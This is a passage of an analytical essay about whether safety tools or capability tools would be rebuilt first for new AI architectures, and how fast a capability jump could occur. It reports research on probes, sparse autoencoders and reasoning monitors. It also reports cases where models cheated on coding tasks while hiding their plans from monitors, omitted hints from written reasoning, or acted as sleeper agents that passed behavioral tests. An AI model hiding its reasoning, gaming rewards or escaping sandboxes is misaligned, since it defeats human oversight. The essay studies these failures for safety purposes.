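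The FlashInfer contest shows no clear pattern across architectures. On the two operations from Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer, code from agents working alone ran at 8 and 74 percent of the speed of code from guided agents. On the three operations from attention and mixture-of-experts models, it ran at 16 to 49 percent. The agents had fewer rounds on the Gated DeltaNet operations.

A cleaner test would compare agents with human experts on a layer invented after the agents' training data ended and on an attention layer of similar difficulty, with equal time for each. The comparison should also cover training recipes, where an agent's habits may matter more than its knowledge of code. A poor first idea for a kernel shows up in the timings within minutes, but a poor first idea about training can look acceptable for days.

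No test of this kind covers a system that changes its weights for each user or learns without backpropagation. Its developers could still give agents a slow but correct program to speed up. They would have less to give agents to help with the training recipe, because neither the agents nor the engineers would have seen many examples of what works.

### What a tenfold speedup of part of the work saves

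Suppose a rebuild takes ten months, with one task following another. Six months go to work that agents can do ten times as fast, such as kernels, ports and support in inference engines. The other four go to full-size training runs, waiting for results and deciding what to try next, which agents don't speed up. The six months shrink to 0.6, so the project takes 4.6 months, or 46 percent of the original time. If f is the share of the work that speeds up and s is the speedup,

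remaining time = (1 − f) + f / s.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Speedup of that share | Remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 2 times | 70 percent |
| 60 percent | 10 times | 46 percent |
| 60 percent | Unlimited | 40 percent |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 19 percent |
| 30 percent (MiniMax's lower figure) | Unlimited | 70 percent |
| 50 percent (MiniMax's upper figure) | Unlimited | 50 percent |

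Once agents do their share of the work ten times as fast, giving them a larger share saves much more time than speeding them up further, which saves little. Even if MiniMax's figures refer to working time and M2.7 did its part instantly, the work would still take at least half as long as before.

The saving is smaller when tasks already overlap. If engineers write the software while researchers run experiments, the original project takes six months instead of ten. Writing the software ten times faster then shortens the project only to four months, because the experiments still take that long. More GPUs can help with experiments that can run side by side, but a full-size run still has to wait for the small tests that determine its settings.

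Studies of ordinary programming show a similar gap between writing code and finishing a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. The formula above gives that 30 percent increase if coding became 2.8 times as fast and made up about 36 percent of the work. The calculation is rough, since 180 percent is the top of a range, but it is consistent with reviewing, testing and deciding what to release taking up much of the time.

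A new architecture's software would pass through the same steps. Ye and colleagues submitted their Kimi Delta Attention kernels to FlashInfer as pull requests, which its maintainers have to review before other people can rely on them. A company with its own engine can skip the public review, but it still has to test the kernels on its own model before using them in a long RL run.

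## Would safety tools or capability tools be rebuilt first?

Fast kernels and working recipes make a new architecture more capable. Developers also need tools to check whether a model is safe, and a change of architecture disrupts some of these tools much more than others. If the safety tools took longer to rebuild, developers could scale up a model before anyone could inspect it properly.

### What each tool reads

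Behavioral tests give a model a prompt and score its response. Text filters screen prompts and answers for dangerous content. Both need only text, so they work with any model that reads and writes it. Monitors of written reasoning also read text, but they work only if the model writes down its steps before it answers.

Interpretability tools read the numbers inside a model. In most language models, these include the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. A probe is a small classifier that computes a score from this list, x, such as w · x + b. Researchers fit w and b using x recorded from labeled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes can detect deceptive intent and high-stakes conversations, often earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read text.

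A sparse autoencoder splits x into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, give the standard form as

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), x̂ = W_D h + b_D, loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|h|.

Here h is the list of features, x̂ is the reconstruction of x from them, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The first part of the loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most features to zero. Ideally, each feature then stands for one concept. In circuit analysis, researchers remove or swap parts of a network to find which parts produce a behavior.

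| Safety tool | What it reads | Replaced layers | Diffusion | Reasoning in hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral tests and text filters | Prompts and answers | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over |
| Monitor of written reasoning | Reasoning text | Carries over | Carries over for finished text | Stops working |
| Probe | Residual stream | Re-tune | Re-tune | Re-tune, with harder labeling |
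| Sparse autoencoder | Residual stream | Re-tune | Rebuild part of the method | Re-tune, with features that are harder to name |
| Circuit analysis | Individual layers | Rebuild for the new layers | Rebuild | Rebuild |

The last column is a judgment from how the tools work, because there is little experimental evidence for it.

### What transferred to recurrent networks

The first tests of interpretability methods on modern recurrent models went fairly well. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applied three methods developed for transformers to Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent designs without attention.

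Researchers first tried steering, which adds a chosen direction to the residual stream to change the model's behavior. They computed each direction from pairs of opposite answers to questions about seven behaviors, including flattery, refusal and resistance to being changed. Steering changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, and by at most 0.2 in a transformer pretrained on the same text. It had little or no effect on refusal or flattery in either model.

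The tuned lens, which reads a model's provisional next-token prediction from its middle layers, worked on Mamba and RWKV as it does on transformers. It needs only a residual stream, which all three architectures have.

The last test is the most relevant to safety. Paulo and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then fitted probes only on prompts with the name "Alice". On harder "Bob" questions, the best probes picked out the true answer with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models therefore still represented the right answer internally, and the probes could detect it.

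If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, transformers often predict "B" using a pair of attention heads called an induction circuit. Mamba has no attention heads, but *Towards Universality* (2024) reports that it uses a similar mechanism with slight differences.

More recently, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reported that 99.98 percent of 12,288 features from a small Mamba model aligned with features from a small transformer, using 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds, because the paper counted a pair as aligned if both features were active on more than 35 percent of the tokens where at least one was.

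The best-matched pair of features scored 0.41, meaning both were active on only 41% of the tokens where at least one was active. Two unrelated features, each active on half of all tokens, would score 0.33 by chance. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they took their thresholds from the data and did not measure how well random pairs match. The models also had only about 100 million parameters each.

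Even between transformers, some findings transfer better than others. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that the similarity between models' internal values, on a scale that runs up to 1, was 0.875 in the layers before the models settled on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after. The paper concludes that findings about how models process input should generalize, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't. The type of attention also mattered. Changing the most influential single head flipped the answer in 43 to 63 percent of cases in models with ordinary attention heads, but in 20 percent of cases in models with grouped-query attention, which MiniMax uses in M3.

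### Hybrids need new explanations

Hybrids divide work between attention and another kind of layer, so a method that examines only attention can miss part of the explanation. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) tested Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0 hybrids on a kind of lookup that earlier research had attributed to attention. The models were given a list of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel", and asked for the value that went with one key.

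Zeng and colleagues found that the recurrent layers determine what the attention layer looks up. They recorded the output of one block of recurrent layers while the model answered a question about one key, then inserted it while the model answered a question about another. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 then gave the first question's answer in 97 to 99 percent of cases. The best existing account of how attention heads retrieve information had no counterpart to this block.

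The experiment also shows how deleting parts of a model, a standard method, can mislead. When Zeng and colleagues removed the same block, the model still answered every question correctly because later layers compensated. An analyst who used only deletion might have concluded that the block was unimportant. In larger models, the same work was spread along a chain of blocks, which makes it harder to trace.

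Granite and Qwen3.5 are both hybrids, but Granite uses Mamba-2 layers and Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet. When Zeng and colleagues replaced Granite's block with Qwen's, without retraining either model, accuracy on the lookup task recovered to between 0.92 and 0.94. An explanation worked out on one hybrid may therefore apply to another, at least for a task this simple.

The division of labor between attention and recurrence also affects how hybrid models follow instructions. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), researchers told a model to answer only in French, then kept either its attention cache or its recurrent state. The model still answered in French with only the recurrent state. With only the attention cache, it answered in English, even though it could name French as the requested language. A monitor that read only the attention cache could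 therefore confirm that a model remembered a safety rule, but not whether the model would follow it.

### Diffusion models

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why many interpretability methods don't apply directly to diffusion models. Researchers often detect a behavior from the predicted next token, for example by checking whether a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "yes" or "no", but a diffusion model has no single next token to read.

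Wang and colleagues built the first sparse autoencoders for diffusion language models, using LLaDA and Dream. They had to make two choices that don't arise with token-by-token models. The first was whether to train on the internal values at masked or visible positions, and they trained a separate autoencoder for each. The second was how to steer a model that makes 30 passes in their tests. They added the chosen direction on every pass, either at all positions or only at those still masked.

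With those changes, the method worked. The steering score combined the gain in the desired concept with the effect on fluency. In the deepest layer tested, Dream scored up to 0.38, compared with −0.02 for Qwen2.5-7B, the transformer from which it was converted. In one middle layer, though, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher. The autoencoders had 16,000 features each and covered six layers, so they gave far from a full account of either model. The features also stayed fairly stable when developers fine-tuned the base model, so a team could train autoencoders before post-training and keep using them.

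### Safety training on other designs

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests with the same methods they use for other post-training, so the formulas carry over to a hybrid. There is little direct evidence on how well the results carry over. Identical preference data affected Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid differently, so safety data might too, and developers would have to measure its effects again.

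Diffusion models can learn refusals by imitation. Preference tuning and RL are a bigger concern, because they may lower the usual estimate of a bad answer's probability without making the answer rarer. This only slows learning in mathematics, but it is a more serious problem for safety training, which is largely meant to make certain answers rare.

A new architecture can fail in ways that transformers don't, as *SpectralGuard* (2026) shows for recurrent memory, so a safety test suite written for transformers would need additional tests.

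### Keeping reasoning readable

Today's reasoning models write out long chains of steps, which developers can check. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a monitor given a model's reasoning caught 95 percent of its attempts to cheat on coding tasks, while one given only its actions caught 60 percent. When they penalized the model for openly planning to cheat, it kept cheating but stopped writing down the plan. The researchers recommended against training directly on the content of the reasoning.

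Written reasoning is also incomplete. In a 2025 Anthropic study, researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 percent of the cases where it used one.

Some architectures would remove written reasoning altogether. In Coconut, which Meta researchers introduced in December 2024, the model feeds its last layer's values back in as the next input instead of turning them into a token. The researchers trained it by gradually replacing written steps with hidden ones. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, a version of GPT-2 scored 34.1 percent with about 8 hidden steps, compared with 42.9 percent with about 25 written tokens. On a logic test, it scored 97.0 percent with hidden steps and 77.5 percent with written reasoning. If later versions closed the gap on mathematics, developers would have a commercial reason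 to use them, because shorter reasoning costs less.

In a joint paper in July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity for safety. They warned that models designed to reason in hidden values might lose it, and asked developers to consider readability when choosing how to train and deploy models.

Practice has been less careful. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed substantial grading pressure on its models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable.

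Replacing layers seems to threaten readability much less than Coconut does. A recurrent layer carries hidden information from token to token, but in Gated DeltaNet the update to the stored table is simple enough for a GPU to compute in parallel. Long chains of dependent steps would therefore still have to pass through written tokens, as in a transformer. This argument is theoretical, and a more complex recurrent layer could weaken it. A diffusion model falls between layer replacement and Coconut. It can write its steps out of order, so a monitor would need the saved drafts as well as the finished reasoning to see how the model reached its answer.

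### Which tools come first

The dates of published work offer a rough measure of the order in which people rebuild tools.

| Design | Introduced | Early capability work | Early interpretability work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | December 2023 | Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter hybrid, March 2024 | Paulo and colleagues, April 2024 |
| LLaDA (diffusion) | February 2025 | Diffu-GRPO, an RL method, April 2025 | Wang and colleagues, February 2026 |
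| Gated DeltaNet in Qwen models | September 2025 | vLLM support, September 2025 | Zeng and colleagues, November 2026 |

For diffusion, RL took two months to appear and sparse autoencoders took twelve. Mamba's gap was only a month, probably because the methods needed nothing beyond a residual stream. Only one of the three interpretability studies, by Wang and colleagues, is presented as the first of its kind, so there may be earlier work that would shorten the other lags. Publication dates also leave out private work at companies.

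Researchers may still lack usable tools after a first paper. In 2026, Nagaraj and colleagues had to train their own autoencoder because no robust public one existed for the middle layers of a Mamba model released in 2023. A public autoencoder was already available for the transformer.

Commercial pressure explains much of this order. A company can't sell a model that runs too slowly or fails at RL, so it fixes those problems first. Few customers would notice if the model had no autoencoder for interpreting it. Interpretability researchers also usually need a trained model, and those outside the company need its weights. AI agents may widen the gap because they can check a new kernel automatically, but Barez and colleagues describe it as an open question whether explanations of a network have an objective right answer.

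The gap is likely to be shorter for some tools. Behavioral tests and filters are available on the first day, and refitting a probe takes little compute. If a developer has 10,000 labeled conversations of 1,000 tokens each, one GPU processing 1,500 tokens per second could run them all through the new model in less than two hours. The developer could reuse labels about the text itself, but would need new examples for labels about the model's own conduct, such as whether it was lying.

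Some safety tools also have commercial uses. Google can use Gemini's probes as misuse filters that need little compute. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that developers have made reasoning more efficient with probes that predict whether an answer will be correct. The paper also tests whether one probe can work on several models if it describes each internal value relative to a fixed set of reference examples. Designers could use Zeng and colleagues' circuit to find which recurrent layers they can safely remove. MiniMax's benchmarks missed its first hybrid's weakness at combining facts, so the company would have had a purely commercial reason to want such tools.

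Companies also sometimes put safety first. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing RL training to improve safety after a wave of misalignment incidents. But they did this after problems had appeared, and they were working with a familiar design.

The most likely order is therefore text-based tests and filters first, then kernels and recipes, with probes soon afterward and detailed circuit analysis last. Developers could change this order by fitting probes and autoencoders to the small models they train while searching for a recipe. A system that keeps learning would be the hardest case. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that a monitor depends on the internal values of one particular version of a model, and that earlier studies had not systematically tested monitors after routine updates.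 A service with a separate learner for each user would have this problem with every user.

### What assurance would survive a jump in capability

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

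The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The review's main point still matters for a new architecture, because a sudden gain in capability would remove the reason that mattered most.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on several claims. The last column below is an assessment of how well each would hold up if a new design were suddenly much more capable.

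| Anthropic's claim | Main evidence | After a jump with a new architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities | Capability tests | Needs new tests at once, and may be false |
| Earlier models give reason to expect no severe hidden misalignment | Track record | Much weaker, because earlier models had another design |
| Training probably did not create such misalignment | Knowledge of the training process | Depends on how much of the training changed |
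| Alignment tests found no sign of it | Assessment of the finished model | Behavioral tests carry over, but tools that read internals need refitting |
| Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm | Monitoring, sandboxes, code review | The software carries over, but a stronger model may defeat it |

Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies can change suddenly with scale. Some of its safeguards, such as protecting model weights and reviewing code before merging it, would work with any architecture. But a sandbox that contained last month's model might not contain a much more capable one.

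Behavioral tests would be the quickest evidence available, but they can be misleading. Cotra writes that companies have no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Barez and colleagues describe "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to hide deceptive behavior. These models passed standard behavioral tests, but probes could detect the hidden behavior from their internal activations. Developers would most need probes after a jump to a new architecture, but probes stop working when a model's internals change.

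The argument from limited capability is already weakening, even without a new architecture. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, evaluators with much greater access to Anthropic's data again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

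A developer would therefore need at least new capability tests, containment built for a stronger model, and probes fitted to the new design's internals before scaling it up. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes wants alignment work done long before then. Labeled datasets, test suites and sandboxes can be ready in advance, but the probes can't be fitted until the first small models of the new kind exist.

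## Would the rebuild slow a sudden jump in capability?

The time developers had to fit probes and build stronger sandboxes would depend on how fast a new design went from interesting to dangerous. Some writers expect this to take weeks or months because the chips already exist, while others expect it to take years, partly because chips are only one input.

### The compute overhang argument

Suppose a new design could match today's best models with a thousandth of their compute. A frontier AI company could then train a model with a thousand times the compute the design needs to match them. It wouldn't have to wait for new chips, power lines or data centers, so going from a small demonstration to the largest possible model might take no longer than one training run.

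According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022 and doubles every seven months. The two figures don't match, since steady doubling at that rate would give about 180-fold growth, but either is a huge increase.

However, these chips are already in use. By spring 2026 demand exceeded supply, and rental prices for four-year-old H100 chips were rising sharply. A developer with a new design would have to take chips away from paying customers or other projects. That is a serious obstacle for a design that is only twice as efficient, because it still needs half of a frontier run's compute to match the old design, but it hardly matters for a design that needs only a thousandth of that run's compute. Second Thoughts also argues that the current leaders are at least as likely to absorb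 a startup's new idea as to be overtaken by it. In that case the idea would reach companies that already have the chips, environments and engineers.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that scaling up filled most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT. Companies have already done that work, so he thinks any frontier laboratory willing to bet on a new paradigm could quickly give it enough compute for a model the size of a human brain. But developers also spent those years learning how to train large models. The "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between parameters and text came only in 2022, partly because finding it took many expensive runs. Today's companies could afford such runs from the start, so the history still supports Alexander's argument, though less clearly than it seems.

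Alexander does not predict a sudden jump. He expects laboratories to ignore alternatives for as long as scaling transformers works. If it stopped working, he thinks they would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, and progress would then continue from where it stopped, at about the old rate. This implies that the rebuild would take little time, which is compatible with smooth progress.

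### Byrnes's case for a very fast jump

Steven Byrnes, of the Astera Institute, predicts a sudden jump. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, is roughly one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. He reasons that the algorithm must be fairly simple because the genome is too small to describe anything very complicated, so somebody may eventually discover it or something like it. A system built on it would start with random settings and learn from experience, as AlphaZero did, instead of imitating text.

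Byrnes guesses that such a system could reach human level with a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new system would need about 2 × 10²², less than a tenth of what Ai2 used to pretrain Olmo Hybrid. Ten H100 GPUs running at full speed would finish in 23 days, close to Byrnes's guess of a couple of weeks. If immature software ran at a tenth of full speed, a developer could make up for it by renting 100 GPUs, which would finish in the same time for about $110,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

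The system would also need few of the other inputs. It would not need a tokenizer, a data mixture tuned to benchmarks or a set of imitation examples. Byrnes therefore expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive version and superintelligence, meaning a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which the same step takes millions of person-years. He puts the calendar time at two years at most, and thinks a single training run might be enough.

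Byrnes starts this forecast only when the new design does something that language models can't, and he concedes that reaching that point could take a lot of work. He guesses that superintelligence will arrive in 5 to 25 years. In the meantime, a few researchers would be speeding up and parallelizing their code, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run. Much of the rebuild would therefore be finished before most people had heard of the design. Work done at that stage would delay the jump but not make it smaller.

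Byrnes adds that getting from the first GPT model in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023 included building huge data centers and training a large pool of experts, which would not have to be repeated. General software has also improved. A feature added to PyTorch in 2023 makes some code run up to twice as fast, and tools for storing checkpoints and managing clusters are much better than in 2018. But developers have optimized many of these tools for generative AI, and even people who expect a quick rebuild concede that some would be useless for a different paradigm. Docker would still be useful because it can package any program, but a library designed around deep learning would help much less with a learner that doesn't use backpropagation.

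The case also assumes that language models will fall short. Byrnes told Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, in early 2026 that he would probably have been surprised by how capable language models had become, but that he still expected them to struggle in territory no human had covered. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he had predicted that they would remain ordinary research aids, like search engines. They already do more than that, since a team of AI agents has post-trained a small model as well as its developers did. Language models might therefore help find the new design and do much of the rebuild, which would make a fast jump more likely, though by a route Byrnes didn't expect.

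### Do methods keep improving for years?

The suddenness of the jump would also depend on how efficient the first working version was. If it were a thousand times less efficient than the best possible version, researchers might need years to close the gap, and capability would rise gradually.

Language models seem to have followed that path. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, a drop of roughly 1,400-fold over seven years. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the compute needed was then falling about fourfold a year.

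In July 2026 Byrnes added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* calling this story somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he wrote, it results from language models' dependence on data and compute, which a brain-like system would not share. He gives the details in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), where he estimates that better learning algorithms have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, about 30 percent a year, excluding the transformer itself and good settings for it. He thinks Epoch's figure is mostly an artifact. The transformer's advantage over older recurrent networks grows with model size, so Epoch's method records progress whenever somebody trains a larger transformer, even if the algorithm hasn't changed.

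Byrnes checks this against nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small model that matches GPT-2 (2019) on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat cost $73, a 600-fold drop. He roughly splits the drop into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software tuning and 8-fold from better text. A learner that didn't depend on text wouldn't gain the 8-fold from better text, and the cheaper hardware already exists, which leaves about 12-fold from algorithms and software tuning to discover.

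The split is a plausible way to reach a known total, but Byrnes measured none of the parts. He says he has no experience of training language models and calls the comparison fairly weak evidence. The estimate also leaves out changes that don't show up as efficiency gains, such as human feedback and reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Those reached products only in 2022 and 2024, and they are a large part of why today's models are useful. A new kind of learner might need similar additions that nobody can foresee.

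### Why critics expect a slower jump

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the most detailed reply under *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that researchers would build a weak version of the new paradigm before a good one, and that their first impressive results would come from running an inefficient version on a huge cluster. He also argues that a large company would have used the same ideas to automate much of AI research more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. On this view, the overhang makes progress more gradual, because large companies can reach each level of ability early by using more compute.

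Greenblatt also doubts that getting from human level to far beyond it would take only trivial extra work. He measures skill in standard deviations. A Go player two standard deviations above the average is better than about 98 percent of players. From AlphaZero's results, Greenblatt estimates that climbing another 5.5 standard deviations, to far beyond the best human, takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. For the AI systems that first match top experts, *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025) gives a lower return, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the method. At that rate, the same climb would take almost 40,000 times as much effective compute.

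The two also disagree about imitation. Greenblatt expects developers to combine any new paradigm with learning from human text, or with existing language models, because this would give useful results earlier. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way, because a system trained to imitate would learn to repeat a puzzling remark, whereas a person would ask what it means. For designs that still process text, the evidence so far supports Greenblatt, since developers have already converted trained transformers into diffusion, byte-level and recurrent models. Nobody has shown anything comparable for a system that learns mainly from experience.

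Another commenter argues from evolution, which improves brains in small steps that each have to be useful. If human intelligence depends on about 20 separate innovations, an AI with half of them should already work to some extent, and researchers would have to find the rest. A different reader replies that engineers developed the steam engine step by step, but somebody who copies a finished engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. Byrnes himself answers that a half-finished system would do nothing that language models don't already do, so people would ignore it.

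In mid-2025, Greenblatt gave a 3 percent chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100-class chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, ahead of any larger group. He also considered a sudden gain worth at least two years of AI progress, perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute. He put the chance of such a gain at 10 percent before AI can fully automate AI research, and at about 20 percent at any time before wildly superhuman AI. He expected the whole transition to take six months to a few years.

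### The electric motor

Economists have a broader reason to expect delay. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared computers, which then seemed to add little to productivity, with electric motors. Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. The big rise in manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s.

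Early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same overhead shafts and belts. Bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because manufacturers could then arrange machines to suit the flow of work and put them in lighter, single-story buildings. Owners of steam-powered factories that still made money had little reason to scrap them, so manufacturers often made the change only when they built new factories.

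Putting recurrent layers into an existing network and training it with the old recipe is a little like installing the one large motor. If companies keep scaling transformers while the returns last, as Alexander expects, they will resemble the factory owners. But factories last for decades, while AI developers replace their models every few months and already own the chips. David was also explaining how long a technology took to raise output across an economy. A new model could far surpass every earlier one in the laboratory years before hospitals and law firms made use of it. Byrnes thinks even that delay would be short, because a system that learned as people do could adapt to a workplace by itself, as a new employee does.

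### When poor software cancels a gain

A simple formula shows when immature software would matter:

net gain = efficiency gain × relative hardware use.

The efficiency gain is how many times less computation the new design needs for the same ability. Relative hardware use is the new design's speed on a chip as a fraction of the old design's speed. A design that needs half the computation but runs at half the speed has a net gain of 1, so it is no better than the old one. A design that needs a thousandth of the computation and runs at a tenth of the speed has a net gain of 100.

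In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that tuning can make a hasty first version about 20 times as fast, and that a threefold improvement may still be available many months later. If the old design is already fully tuned, those guesses give these net gains:

| Efficiency gain | Hasty first version (1/20 speed) | Many months later (1/3 speed) | Fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
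| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 5 | 33 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 330 | 1,000 |

A twofold gain could go unnoticed for months. Olmo Hybrid needed about a third fewer training tokens than its transformer twin, but at first it generated its longest answers at only half the twin's speed. A tenfold gain would start as a loss and turn positive as the software improved, so the rebuild would make the improvement gradual. A thousandfold gain would be dramatic from the first day. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, it would eventually be worth 3.6 standard deviations, and a hasty first version would already deliver 2 of them.

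AI agents shorten the slow phase, since they now write kernels that rival those of human experts. The formula also assumes that the hardware can run the design reasonably well once engineers have tuned it. One commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a brain-like network needs many long-distance connections, which GPUs handle badly. The commenter cites an unchecked chatbot estimate that matching the brain on this measure would take 5,000 GPUs. If that were right, compressing 25 years of human experience into three months would take 500,000 GPUs, and only the largest companies could try it.

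The formula leaves out failures that speed can't fix, such as Jamba's instability at full size, which no number of extra chips would have solved. It also leaves out the time a team needs to discover that its settings are wrong.

### The longest chain of tasks

Adding up the time for every item on a rebuilding list exaggerates the delay, because teams can work on many items at once. A project takes as long as its longest chain of tasks that must be done in order.

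Suppose a well-equipped company has a design that works in small tests. The durations below, in months, are assumptions. One column is for a design about twice as efficient as today's, which needs training runs of the usual size, and the other is for a design about a thousand times as efficient, whose runs are short and cheap.

| Task | Has to wait for | Twofold gain | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
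| Tune small models | Nothing | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Write training kernels | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Medium-size test run | Tuning and kernels | 1 | 0.25 |
| Full-size training run | Test run | 2 | 0.5 |
| Add support to the inference engine | Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Adapt environments and graders | Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Post-training | Full-size run, engine, environments | 2 | 1 |
| Capability and safety tests | Post-training | 1 | 1 |
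| **Sum of all tasks** | | **12.5** | **8.25** |
| **Longest chain** | | **7.5** | **4** |

For the twofold gain, the longest chain of dependent steps is tuning, the test run, the full-size run, post-training and the final tests. Writing the software is not part of this chain. If agents wrote the kernels, the engine support and the environments ten times as fast, the combined length of all the steps would fall from 12.5 months to 8, but the project would still take 7.5 months.

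With the thousandfold gain, training runs are so short that work on software and environments becomes the longest chain of tasks, at four months. If agents did this work ten times as fast, the project would take 3.25 months. Abundant compute therefore shifts the delay from experiments to software, which agents speed up best.

Real projects have taken about as long as the slower column, or longer. Moonshot needed nine months to get from a medium-size test to Kimi K3, and MiniMax's M3 came seven months after M2. The table also assumes nothing goes wrong. Repeating a failed full-size run would add two months to the first project but only about a week to the second, because post-training there has to wait for the engine and environments anyway.

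An unsolved research problem can make the chain much longer, and adding staff may not shorten it. For example, researchers haven't settled on a way to estimate the probability that a diffusion model gives a particular answer. A design that changed how models learn could easily run into several problems of this kind.

### What would the rate-limiter be?

Byrnes challenges anyone who expects capability to rise smoothly to name the bottleneck that would slow it. The bottleneck would have to let the new design do impressive things that are clearly on the way to general intelligence, yet keep it from reaching superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. An obstacle that stops the design from working at all doesn't count, because it only delays the start of the rise.

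If the efficiency gain is very large, rebuilding most of the inputs would do little to slow a sudden jump in capability. Text, filters and tokenizers either carry over or aren't needed. Fixing slow kernels and building an inference engine takes months, but a rich developer can cover part of the gap with more chips. Training recipes are more likely to slow the jump, but a developer can try many in parallel when each run needs little compute, and an unstable recipe usually produces an unimpressive model.

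The need for practice environments comes closer to slowing a sudden jump. A system that learned from experience might become superb at programming and mathematics, where automatic graders exist, and stay ordinary at running a company or treating patients. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* points out that game-playing systems had perfect feedback and could fail without consequences, which is rarely true elsewhere. A developer could buy 10,000 custom tasks at $2,000 each for $20 million, but spending more wouldn't shorten feedback that takes a year to arrive. Byrnes would answer that people learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours without anybody designing a course for them. The need for environments would therefore slow the jump only if the new system were a much less general learner than a person.

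Greenblatt suggests that the efficiency of the algorithm could slow a sudden jump. He imagines a first version that needs a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. He estimated in mid-2025 that one lifetime of brain compute, about 3 × 10²³ operations, cost roughly $200,000, so training this version would cost about $200 million, which the largest companies could pay immediately. Going far beyond the experts would then take another 30-fold to 40,000-fold increase in effective compute, and chips alone could not supply the upper part of that range.

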